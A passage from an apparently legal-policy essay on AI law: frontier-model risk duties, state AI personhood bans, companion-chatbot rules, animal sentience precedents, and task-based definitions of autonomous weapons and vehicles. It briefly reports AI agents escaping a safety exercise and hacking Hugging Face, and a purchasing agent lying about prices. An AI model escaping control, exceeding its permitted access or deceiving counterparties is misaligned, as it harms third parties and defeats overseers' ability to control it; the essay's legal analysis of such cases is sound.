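The Commission has two possible replies based on the Act's text. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which might describe what happened on Hugging Face's computers. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The second reply is stronger. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from their *development*, as well as their sale and use, and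 that duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The companies could answer that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, so the outcome may depend on which models the agents used and whether customers already had access to them.

California's SB 53 addresses this more directly. It requires a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, whether or not the company sells the model.

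## Laws about AI personhood, sentience and companion chatbots

The frontier-model laws compare an AI system with a human criminal but leave open whether it has a mind. Some US states have tried to declare by statute that AI can't be a person or can't feel anything. Other laws restrict chatbots that act like friends, regardless of whether they have minds. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as consumer products.

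### Declaring that AI is not a person

Idaho passed the first of these laws in 2022. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that AI, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Legislature (2024) enacted a law that bars any government body, including a court, from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, and defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of another kind of person, such as a company.

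AI was a minor concern in both states. In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) reviewed the hearings and found that the sponsors worried mostly about rivers, trees and farm animals. The Idaho sponsor's first draft denied personhood to "animals", a term that can include humans, and made no exception for companies, so it could have affected people and every corporation in the state. The sponsor introduced a corrected bill within a week.

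Other states have followed, with mixed success.

| State | What the text does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI | In force since July 2022 |
| Utah | Stops government bodies granting or recognising AI personhood | In force since May 2024 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI from the word "person" in the state code | Became law in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would declare that AI is not a person | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate |
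| Missouri | Would declare AI nonsentient | Died in the 2026 session |
| Ohio (HB 469) | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | In a House committee |
| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood and stop people using it as a shield from criminal liability | Proposal announced in September 2026 |

The Tennessee entry comes from FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the Oklahoma one from HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026), and the Missouri one from the legislative tracker Ungovr. Ohio's bill will lapse if legislators don't pass it by their December deadline. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that they would probably miss it.

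The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights organisation, challenged Utah's law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law was vague and unconstitutional. The State of Utah (2025) replied that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue and were asking a court to make policy. Liebman reports that a trial court dismissed the case in May 2025 because it was not a dispute that a court could properly decide.

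Sentience is the capacity to have feelings, such as pain, and a legislature can be wrong about who has it. Personhood is a legal status, which the law already gives to companies and, in some places, to rivers. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* notes that Utah's code refers to "unborn persons". An experiment might conceivably show that a declaration of nonsentience is mistaken, but no experiment could show that Idaho's personhood law is mistaken.

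### What depends on the declaration

Sponsors often say they want to stop companies from blaming their software. In Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Oklahoma's sponsor gave the example of a self-driving car crash, arguing that if AI is not a person, "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI".

This doesn't follow. Liebman found no court anywhere that has recognised an AI system as a person, so companies can't currently make it the defendant. A company can still argue that its staff took reasonable care and that nobody was at fault. Denying the car personhood doesn't prevent that argument, so the injured passenger needs a rule about who pays.

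Ohio's bill does contain such rules, in separate sections. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any harm the system causes. Owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and owners or developers must report serious incidents. In the soda case, the supplier could sue the buyer for its loss without showing that anyone there knew about the false quote.

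None of these duties mentions sentience. If legislators deleted the declaration, owners would still have the same duties. The bans on AI systems marrying, owning property and serving as company directors would also remain, because each has its own section. The declaration would matter only if someone tried to use another law to protect AI systems from suffering.

The bill could also cause confusion because it provides that no AI system shall "be considered to possess" self-awareness, while AI testers use similar words for something they can measure, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The wording leaves room for a company to argue that a state inspector has to ignore such a result, though that would be a bad reading of the bill.

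The wording of the liability rules matters far more to a victim. An "owner" includes anyone who "creates" an AI system, which describes most developers, but another provision makes developers liable only for defects or negligence. The phrase "directed or employed" may exclude developers from the broader owner rule, but a court would have to decide. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the legislature's official summary, notes that the bill also defines "emergent properties" but then never uses the term.

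The Kentucky proposal has the same two parts. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI is not a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability. According to *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026), the concern is people who use AI to carry out a crime. The doctrine of the innocent agent already covers a manager who tells a purchasing agent to invent quotes. If the manager knew nothing about the quotes, a rule against using AI as a shield would not supply the missing knowledge.

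Ohio's bill would prohibit the AI-run "algorithmic corporation" that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose, because no AI system could be a director or manager. Utah's law probably would not, because the legal person would be the company. Utah's definition may also allow O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal to give agents duties without rights, since it refers to "rights and obligations" together.

### If scientific opinion changes

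Tony Rost, who runs The Harder Problem, argues against these laws in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, but objects that none of the laws expires or provides for a review of the science. Rost also objects that the wording of a declaration doesn't show whether it is correct.

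Rost proposes a ten-year sunset clause, so that legislators would have to vote again to keep the law. At a minimum, legislators should have to review the law if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has materially changed. The sponsors would give up very little under either provision, since companies would remain liable in the meantime.

Rost also warns of a chilling effect on research and compares the bills to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred a US health agency from using funds to promote gun control. Funding for gun violence research fell by 96%. The comparison is weak because the amendment applied to the budget of the agency that paid for the research, while the AI bills, as Rost concedes, don't restrict research funding.

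These laws take the decision about AI personhood away from judges, who might otherwise have extended personhood case by case. A later legislature can still repeal the laws.

There is a serious argument for keeping the law flexible about AI sentience. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Liebman argues that if a system could suffer, its suffering would matter morally, and that a programmer might be able to create billions of such systems with a few keystrokes. Even a fairly small chance of harm on that scale seems to justify some precaution.

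The main worry about AI personhood is that powerful humans could exploit artificial persons, an argument Liebman cites from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant. A company that owned a million AI systems with free speech and property rights would gain a great deal of influence, and it could use the systems to protect itself from lawsuits.

Both concerns are reasonable, and the law on animals shows that they don't have to conflict. A dog is property in US law and can't sue, but torturing one is still a crime. Legislators could similarly forbid people to mistreat certain AI systems without giving those systems money, votes or a right to sue. Idaho's and Utah's laws would probably permit this, since they also deny personhood to animals but left animal cruelty laws in place. A declaration that AI is nonsentient "for all purposes", as in Ohio's bill, would be a much bigger obstacle. People who care about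 AI interests therefore have more reason to worry about declarations of nonsentience than about bans on personhood.

### Chatbots that act like friends

Most recent chatbot legislation does not address whether chatbots feel anything. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Legislators are mainly responding to cases in which teenagers became attached to a chatbot and harmed themselves.

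California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was human. The operator must also have a procedure for users who talk about suicide.

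The disclosure duty would still apply if scientists discovered that chatbots have feelings, because a sentient chatbot wouldn't be human. The definition would be less likely to hold. New York's first companion law, which AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) summarises, instead covers systems "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship. A draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 takes a third approach, covering services that simulate a human personality, thinking and way of communicating, and that interact emotionally with users.

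The three definitions give different results for three common products.

| Definition | Companion app | General assistant | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: "capable of" meeting social needs | Covered | Probably covered if it remembers past conversations | Exempt if used only for customer service |
| New York (2025): "designed to" simulate a relationship | Covered | Disputable, since the developer can say it was designed for work | Not covered |
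| China's draft: simulates a personality and interacts emotionally | Covered | Depends on how it talks to users | Probably not covered |

California's capability trigger is the broadest. Someone might use a general assistant to write code in the morning and tell it about a divorce in the evening. If it responds kindly and asks about the divorce the next day, it looks capable of meeting a social need. The exemption for productivity tools wouldn't apply, because it covers only bots that people use for nothing else.

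An airline's customer-service bot may run on the same model as a companion app, and it can respond just as kindly when a passenger mentions flying to a funeral. Capability alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two, so the distinction depends on the exemption for customer-service bots. That exemption is based on use, which makes it harder to apply if a lonely passenger starts chatting with the airline's bot every night.

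"Social needs" is also an odd test for an inspector to apply because it depends on the user's mind, much as the old deception offences in English fraud law depended on the victim's. An inspector can check whether a chatbot remembers a user's birthday or says it missed them, but not whether doing so met a social need. The legislature would have done better to rely on the chatbot's features alone.

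New York's "designed to" wording is easier for a developer to escape, although internal documents about making users attached would be good evidence against the developer. Under the Chinese draft, a regulator would have to read conversations, which are the best evidence of what a chatbot does but include people's most private messages.

Companies have noticed that these definitions determine which products the laws cover. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write the safety rules to exempt some of their key products.

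California has since kept its approach and added duties. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that a law signed in September requires operators of companion chatbots to assess the risks to children, undergo independent child safety audits and limit by default how long a child can chat. Compliance with these requirements is much easier to check than whether a product counts as a companion.

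### Chatbots that claim to have feelings

New York went further in October 2026 by banning companion chatbots from saying certain things to children. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the law lists a dozen "unsafe" features and takes effect on January 1. The attorney general can sue, and a court could order the company to shut the chatbot down.

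The New York State Senate bill text bars outputs suggesting that the companion is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". This is a behaviour trigger because an investigator can find a sentence such as "I get sad when you leave" in a log, and the sentence breaks the rule whether or not it is true.

The rule also seems to ban much harmless play. A 16-year-old studying *Romeo and Juliet* could not ask a companion to answer as Juliet, since Juliet is a fictional human. The law also bans flattery, which may be hard to tell from encouragement when a child shows the chatbot a poem. Levy quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

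The law firm Fox Rothschild summarises the bill as also covering outputs that are deceptive about "the non-sentient nature" of the companion. That wording assumes that the companion has no feelings. If a 15-year-old asks a chatbot whether it is conscious, it might answer that most experts think not but nobody knows for sure. That is a fair summary of the evidence, but a lawyer could call it deceptive if the law takes non-sentience as given. A rule against claiming to have feelings would have protected children just as well, without depending on an assumption that new science could show to be false.

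A developer will probably comply by training the model to deny having feelings. This is sensible for a product that talks to lonely children, but it makes the chatbot's denials worthless as evidence about whether it feels anything.

State attorneys general can sometimes sue over chatbots without relying on a definition of a companion. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October under their ordinary consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults.

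### Chatbots as products

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would classify chatbots as consumer products and require providers to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user", Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill does not refer to a chatbot's mental states or use the word "companion". It passed its first committee in October by 5 votes to 1, with one abstention or absence, and was before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in November.

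The bill's trigger is a chatbot's effect, so it can apply equally to the companion app, the general assistant and the airline's bot. An injured user wouldn't have to show that the provider designed the chatbot to create attachment or knew that it might. The bill also covers businesses that make someone else's chatbot available, so the airline couldn't defend itself just by blaming the company that built the model.

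Causation becomes the main dispute instead. If a teenager who was already depressed talks to a chatbot for months and then attempts suicide, a court has to decide how much the chatbot contributed. The chat logs will help, but they won't show what would have happened without the chatbot.

As Giella describes it, the duty is also stricter than most product law. A ladder manufacturer is normally liable for a fall only if the ladder is defective. But if a chatbot sensibly recommends jogging and the user breaks an ankle, the use of the chatbot arguably caused the injury. Courts would presumably limit this liability, but until they did, providers might make their chatbots refuse to give any health advice. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, reduces that risk by giving companies a defence if they made reasonable efforts to prevent harm, but this makes the victim's case depend once again on how careful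 the company was.

A5607 protects users, so it would not help a supplier lied to by someone else's purchasing agent. It would also leave open whether AI is sentient. The consumer groups behind the model bill treat chatbots as products and not people, but classifying a chatbot as a product for the purposes of compensation doesn't settle whether it can suffer.

### How Britain dealt with octopuses and crabs

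The UK has already legislated for beings whose sentience is disputed. Its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires attention to the welfare of animals "as sentient beings", but doesn't define sentience. Instead, it lists the animals it covers: vertebrates other than humans, cephalopod molluscs such as octopuses, and decapod crustaceans such as crabs and lobsters. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation.

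The original bill covered only vertebrates. The government commissioned a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence on cephalopods and decapods. Their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021) drew on more than 300 studies and assessed the animals against eight criteria, most of which are hard to apply to a language model.

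| Criterion for animals | Would it work for a language model? |
|---|---|
| Has nociceptors (receptors that detect harmful stimuli) | No clear equivalent |
| Has brain regions that integrate information from different senses | Perhaps, since many models combine text, images and sound |
| Has connections between those receptors and those brain regions | No clear equivalent |
| Responds differently to harm after anaesthetics or painkillers | No clear equivalent |
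| Trades off a threat against a reward | Yes, but a model can imitate it |
| Protects or tends an injury | No, it has no body to injure |
| Learns new associations, beyond simply getting used to a stimulus | Yes, but so does a spam filter |
| Values painkillers when injured | No, although it can say that it would |

The reviewers graded their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. They counted high or very high confidence on at least seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, and on five or six as strong evidence. They had that much confidence on seven criteria for octopuses and five for true crabs. The evidence for some other decapods was weaker, partly because few people had studied them, but the reviewers recommended including all cephalopods and decapods. The government amended the bill to include them.

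This worked because scientists dealt with the contested question of sentience before Parliament fixed the list. An official applying the Act only has to know whether an animal is a decapod, which any zoologist can answer. The Act specifies the groups it covers, so The Regulatory Review's article is wrong to praise Britain for setting up a committee "rather than legislating which species qualify". The Animal Sentience Committee instead reports on whether the government has properly considered the effects of its policies on animals, and ministers must then respond to Parliament.

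The Act's duties are also light. It binds the government, and doesn't itself stop a restaurant from boiling a lobster alive. Wrongly including shrimps would do very little harm, so it was easier to act on evidence that fell short of proof. A law that made it a crime to delete a sentient AI system would need much better evidence.

A legislature could copy the procedure for AI by publishing the criteria first, having experts grade the evidence, and letting a minister update the list. The list itself would be much harder to copy, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight and keep the name, whereas a crab's nervous system stays the same. Entries that described designs instead of products would go out of date, as other rules based on technique do.

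The more serious problem is imitation. In one experiment that the review considered, the biologist Robyn Crook injected octopuses with acetic acid. They came to prefer a chamber where Crook had given them a local anaesthetic, while octopuses that had not been injected with the acid did not. The octopuses could not have copied this behaviour from human writing about painkillers, so relief from pain is a good explanation.

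In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues had language models play a game for points and told them that the highest-scoring choice would bring a "pain" penalty. Several models gave up points once the stated pain was intense enough. The same behavior in a crab would count as some evidence of sentience under the fifth criterion. But the models may have learned from human writing that people avoid pain, and the researchers did not conclude that they felt any. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch uses the term "gaming problem" for the difficulty that a system trained on descriptions of human feelings can reproduce the signs of those feelings whether or not it has them.

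Because a model can imitate expressions of feeling whether or not it feels anything, its behaviour is poor evidence either way, and a review of AI would have to rely more on what happens inside the system. Rost mentions research that Anthropic published in April 2026, which found representations resembling emotions inside its model and evidence that they influence its behaviour. This is harder to dismiss than a chatbot's claim to be sad. But a model probably needs some representation of sadness to write a convincing sad character, and the researchers cautioned that their findings don't show whether the model feels anything. Theories of consciousness differ on which internal features would show it, so an expert panel on AI would have to start by debating the criteria.

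## Weapons and vehicles: defining autonomy by the task

Weapons and car regulators defined "autonomous" long before anyone drafted a chatbot law. Britain's Ministry of Defence first defined it using a mental-state term. Most others defined it by whether a person was doing a particular task, such as choosing a target or steering.

### A weapon that understands its orders

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the UK Ministry of Defence described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It classed a system that only followed programmed rules as "automated", even if no one supervised it.

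Under this wording, a missile that searches a valley for tanks and attacks the first one it finds is not autonomous, because it only matches sensor readings to a stored description and does not understand why the commander wants tanks destroyed. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, the definition seems to require a degree of self-awareness close to general AI. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* also places the definition "in the realm of science fiction". Article 36, a British group that campaigns for limits on weapons, was more worried that the UK could buy weapons that choose and attack targets without acceptable human control, and still truthfully say that they were not autonomous. The government was then promising that it had no fully autonomous weapons and would not develop any, but no real weapon met its definition.

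A House of Lords committee on AI agreed with the critics in 2018. It called the definition "clearly out of step" with those of other governments and asked for a new one within eight months. The government replied that it had no plans to change the definition, but by 2023 it no longer had an official one. A second Lords committee, in its report *Proceed with Caution*, was surprised by this and urged the government to adopt one. The government declined in 2024. The ministry said that the term had taken on meanings beyond the literal one, and that a narrow definition could soon be out of date and hinder international talks.

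The worry that a definition will go out of date is reasonable, as the ministry's own 2011 wording shows. A language model can now turn an order like "keep the supply road open tonight" into a plan. A functionalist might call that understanding, but Searle would not. Officials applying the 2011 wording today would have to decide which view is right, and if they sided with the functionalist, they would classify some planning software as autonomous while still excluding the tank-hunting missile. But without a definition of autonomous weapons, Parliament can't check whether a promise about them is being kept.

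### The American test

The US Department of Defense has defined autonomous weapons by their task since 2012. Its Directive 3000.09 describes an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, goes through the 2023 update line by line in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* and finds the core of this definition unchanged. To apply it to the tank-hunting missile, an inspector only has to determine whether the missile or an operator selected the tank.

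The word "can" makes the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon a capability trigger. A weapon with several modes counts as autonomous if one of them is, even if crews rarely use that mode. By contrast, the directive defines a *semi-autonomous* weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. "Intended" is a mental-state term, but it describes the people who designed the weapon and plan to use it.

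The meaning of the verb "select" has been less clear. In a Future of Life Institute article, the researcher Heather Roff asks whether it means anything more than "detect". The 2023 update partly resolves this by defining the "specific target group" that an operator may choose for a semi-autonomous weapon. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. Scharre thinks this is the most significant clarification in the document.

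It still leaves hard cases. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm searches for them one by one. The formation the operator chose no longer exists. Tan thinks this arguably breaks the chain of human judgement, and that it's unclear whether the commander who approved the strike would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

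The definition is also very broad. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that tests of this kind cover ordinary systems that armed forces have used for decades. This breadth does less harm than it might because the directive doesn't ban anything and, as Lawfare explains, only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in an emergency, and some supervised defensive weapons are exempt.

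The directive's requirement for these weapons is much vaguer than its test for identifying them. Designers must make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. According to Tan, nobody has formally defined that phrase, and American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, since the right level depends on the circumstances. The directive therefore uses a mental-state term, "judgment", but applies it to humans and includes it in the duty rather than in the test that triggers the duty.

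### Why diplomats argued over "identify"

International talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members gave the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), whose draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

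This definition adds a third task to the American test, and a weapon must perform all three by itself to meet it. Each added task gives a government another way to argue that a weapon falls outside the definition, since a human only has to perform one of them.

Suppose an analyst spends the morning labelling vehicles in a drone video as military or civilian. In the afternoon, a munition receives the labels, picks one of the military vehicles and destroys it. The munition selected and engaged the vehicle, but a government could say that a human identified the target.

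Drafters had taken "identify" out of an earlier version. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the group's Dutch chair put the word back and tried to prevent the narrowing with a new subparagraph, under which a weapon still counts if a human "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Several observers thought this was not enough. The subparagraph settles the case of an operator who tells a munition to attack any tank of a certain model, but not clearly that of the analyst, who labelled actual vehicles and set no parameters.

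Adding the verb "identify" is reasonable because it would exclude landmines. A landmine goes off under whatever presses on it, so someone could loosely say that it "selects" its victim, but nobody would say that it identifies one. The Pentagon has a simpler solution. It lists mines among the weapons its directive doesn't cover, which removes one kind of weapon without changing the rest of the definition.

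### Two weapons, three definitions

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target. Some attack only what an operator has picked. Others, such as Israel's Harpy, find their own targets. The Harpy searches for radar signals and dives at the source. The US Navy's Phalanx, a ship's defence gun, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without anyone pressing a button.

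| Weapon | Britain's 2011 wording | US directive | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition sent to hit one tank that an operator picked | Not autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Not covered |
| Loitering munition choosing among vehicles that an analyst labelled | Not autonomous | Probably autonomous | Disputable |
| Loitering munition hunting for any radar of a certain type | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Covered |
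| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Not autonomous | Autonomous, but usually exempt from senior review | Covered, unless states exclude it |

The first row is based on a Council on Foreign Relations article, which explains that the American test excludes munitions that wait for the right moment to strike a target a person has chosen. A change of software or orders can therefore move the same aircraft between the first and third rows.

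The gun is probably the most autonomous weapon in the table, but few people want to ban it, because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond and the gun normally fires at objects rather than people. The US directive classes the gun as autonomous but exempts it if an operator supervises it and it defends against sudden or massed attacks on equipment the crew is protecting. The UN draft has no such exemption yet, although it mentions "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems". It seems better to define the task broadly and exempt particular uses openly than to narrow the definition until it excludes the gun, because the narrower definition would exclude other weapons too.

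### What happened in Geneva

The expert group finished its work in September 2026. On the last scheduled day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that resistance from the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement. A United Nations transcript records the chair proposing to "stop the clock" and resume at 7.30 that evening. The delegates continued past midnight, but the group's report is officially dated September 4.

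They did adopt it by consensus, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the result "significantly watered down". 谭's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary of a *Washington Post* account for China's Xinhua news agency, reports that American and Russian diplomats made sweeping changes in a closed meeting on the final day. Each country had about ten lawyers there, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up. The two countries deleted passages that required weapons to operate predictably and reliably and asked users to take account of ethics. They removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected, which IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports.

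The last deletion matters most for enforcement. An investigator can check a log to see whether someone reviewed a target before a strike. It is much harder to establish whether the strike involved the "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the December draft, because two governments can disagree about what was appropriate in that context.

The treaty's members then met in November for a Review Conference, where they could have opened formal negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, and campaigners counted 98 that supported or were open to a binding agreement. But the members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

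In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) traces how the wording changed over the final night. Delegates started with a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At around two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

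The expert group will therefore spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross has the better case, since the same two countries can block a binding text again in 2028.

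Tan blames the slow progress of these talks partly on disagreement about definitions, which is fair for the earlier years. But in December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a definition, and the disputes that followed in September and November were mostly about what humans must do and whether the rules would be legally binding. A better definition would not have changed the position of the US, which wanted voluntary norms, or of Russia, which argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient.

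The American definition may also change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. Tan hopes the update will keep the basic test and explain how it applies to current weapons.

### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, divides the task more finely. Its J3016 standard sorts driving features into six levels, according to which parts of the driving a person still does.

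| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver and system share them | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | System | System | System |
| 5 | System | System | System |

A Level 3 or 4 feature works only in the conditions the manufacturer designed it for, such as motorways in dry weather. A Level 5 feature would work anywhere a competent person could drive.

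None of SAE's level names use the word "autonomous", and SAE advises against using it. In robotics it meant a system with the ability and authority to make decisions by itself, but people gradually began using it for anything automated. The word also doesn't show whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from a control centre. SAE notes that lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government, and that even the most advanced driving system doesn't govern itself, because it follows its algorithms and its users' commands, such as a passenger's choice of destination.

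The levels have a weakness as legal triggers because a feature's level depends on what its manufacturer designed it to do, and SAE accepts that no set of tests can conclusively establish the level. If two cars drive equally well through a city, but one manufacturer tells the driver to keep watching the road and the other says there is no need, the first car is Level 2 and the second is at least Level 3. A company that wants to avoid the rules for higher levels can tell drivers to keep watching, whether or not it expects them to.

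### Travelling "autonomously" in British law

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps the word "autonomously" but gives it a meaning that an investigator can check. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if it meets two conditions:

- Equipment in the vehicle, and not an individual, is controlling its motion.
- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving".

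Two taxis with nobody in the driver's seat could look the same to a pedestrian even though only one is travelling autonomously. An employee in a control room watches the first taxi's cameras with a hand near a brake button. The second is the autonomous one because it drives without anyone watching, even if it sometimes sends the control room a request for guidance about a blocked road.

The phrase "with a view to" refers to a purpose, so the definition does depend on a person's state of mind. But a court has plenty of evidence of that purpose, such as the person's job description, shift rota and screen.

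Read alone, the definition means that even an ordinary car with lane-keeping and cruise control briefly travels autonomously if its driver falls asleep, because equipment is controlling the car and nobody is monitoring it. Under the Act, the driver remains responsible because the car has no authorised self-driving feature. The government can authorise such a feature only if the manufacturer designed it to let the car travel autonomously and the car can do so safely and legally.

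Authorisation also determines who is responsible. A company must agree to be the "authorised self-driving entity", which answers for how the car drives. While the feature is on, the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car is driven, but must take over when the car issues a proper request. Services with no such person on board need a licensed operator. The safety principles behind these rules must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Such a standard would be hard to write for a task that lacked driving's century of human practice and court judgments.

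The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet applied it to a real crash.

### California and the name "Autopilot"

In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Drivers had to supervise both features constantly.

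California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles begin at SAE Level 3. Tesla had told the department that its city driving feature was Level 2, which kept the feature outside those rules. That classification didn't help Tesla's case, because it meant that by the company's own account, a car sold with "Full Self-Driving Capability" could not fully drive itself.

Tesla answered that it told drivers to stay attentive, and that the department had known about the names for years without objecting. In late 2025 an administrative law judge rejected these defences and found that "Full Self-Driving Capability" was plainly false and that "Autopilot" was ambiguous in a way that misled people. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The department accepted the findings but gave Tesla time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)"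 to the name of Full Self-Driving. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, and the department dropped the suspension.

The department compared what the company told customers with what the driver still had to do, much as the FTC would compare an advertised price with the price charged, so nobody in the case had to decide what autonomy is. The advertising rules also work well with the permit rules. A company that describes its system as limited to avoid the permit rules can't then advertise it as more capable, and one that advertises a car that drives itself invites questions about its permits.

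But more than three years passed between the accusation and the ruling, and by then Tesla had sold many cars under both names. The case also changed only what Tesla calls its features, not how safe they are. Britain's Act similarly makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can safely drive itself unmonitored.

### Would this work for general-purpose AI?

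Driving and firing are bounded tasks, so an inspector can list the parts of each and ask who or what performs them. The law can also hold someone responsible, such as the commander who launched the munition or the company that applied for authorisation. In Britain, a company must take on the role of operator before a self-driving car can use the road.

A general-purpose model can have both features once a company gives it a particular job. A law could define an agent as buying autonomously if software places the orders and nobody reviews them in order to stop bad ones. That would cover the purchasing agent that lied about the price of sodas, and the buyer would be the obvious operator. A manager who approves 400 orders an hour without reading them would raise a further problem, which also arises with other automated decisions.

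Autonomy is harder to define by task for the underlying model. It can negotiate, write software and answer medical questions, so no list of its tasks would be complete, and no engineer designed it for a limited set of conditions, as a self-driving car might be designed for dry motorways. Agents also leave the task they were given, whereas a self-driving car that takes a wrong turn is still driving. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face were supposed to be completing assignments, and a definition of autonomy based on those assignments would not have covered hacking another company.

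Tan describes AI agents that would combine incoming data and propose courses of action to military commanders, and doubts that the Pentagon's categories make clear where such agents belong. Suppose an agent reduces 500 possible targets to three, and an officer picks one for a guided missile. The missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target. The agent did most of the selecting, but it is not a weapon, so a definition that covers only the missile leaves it out.

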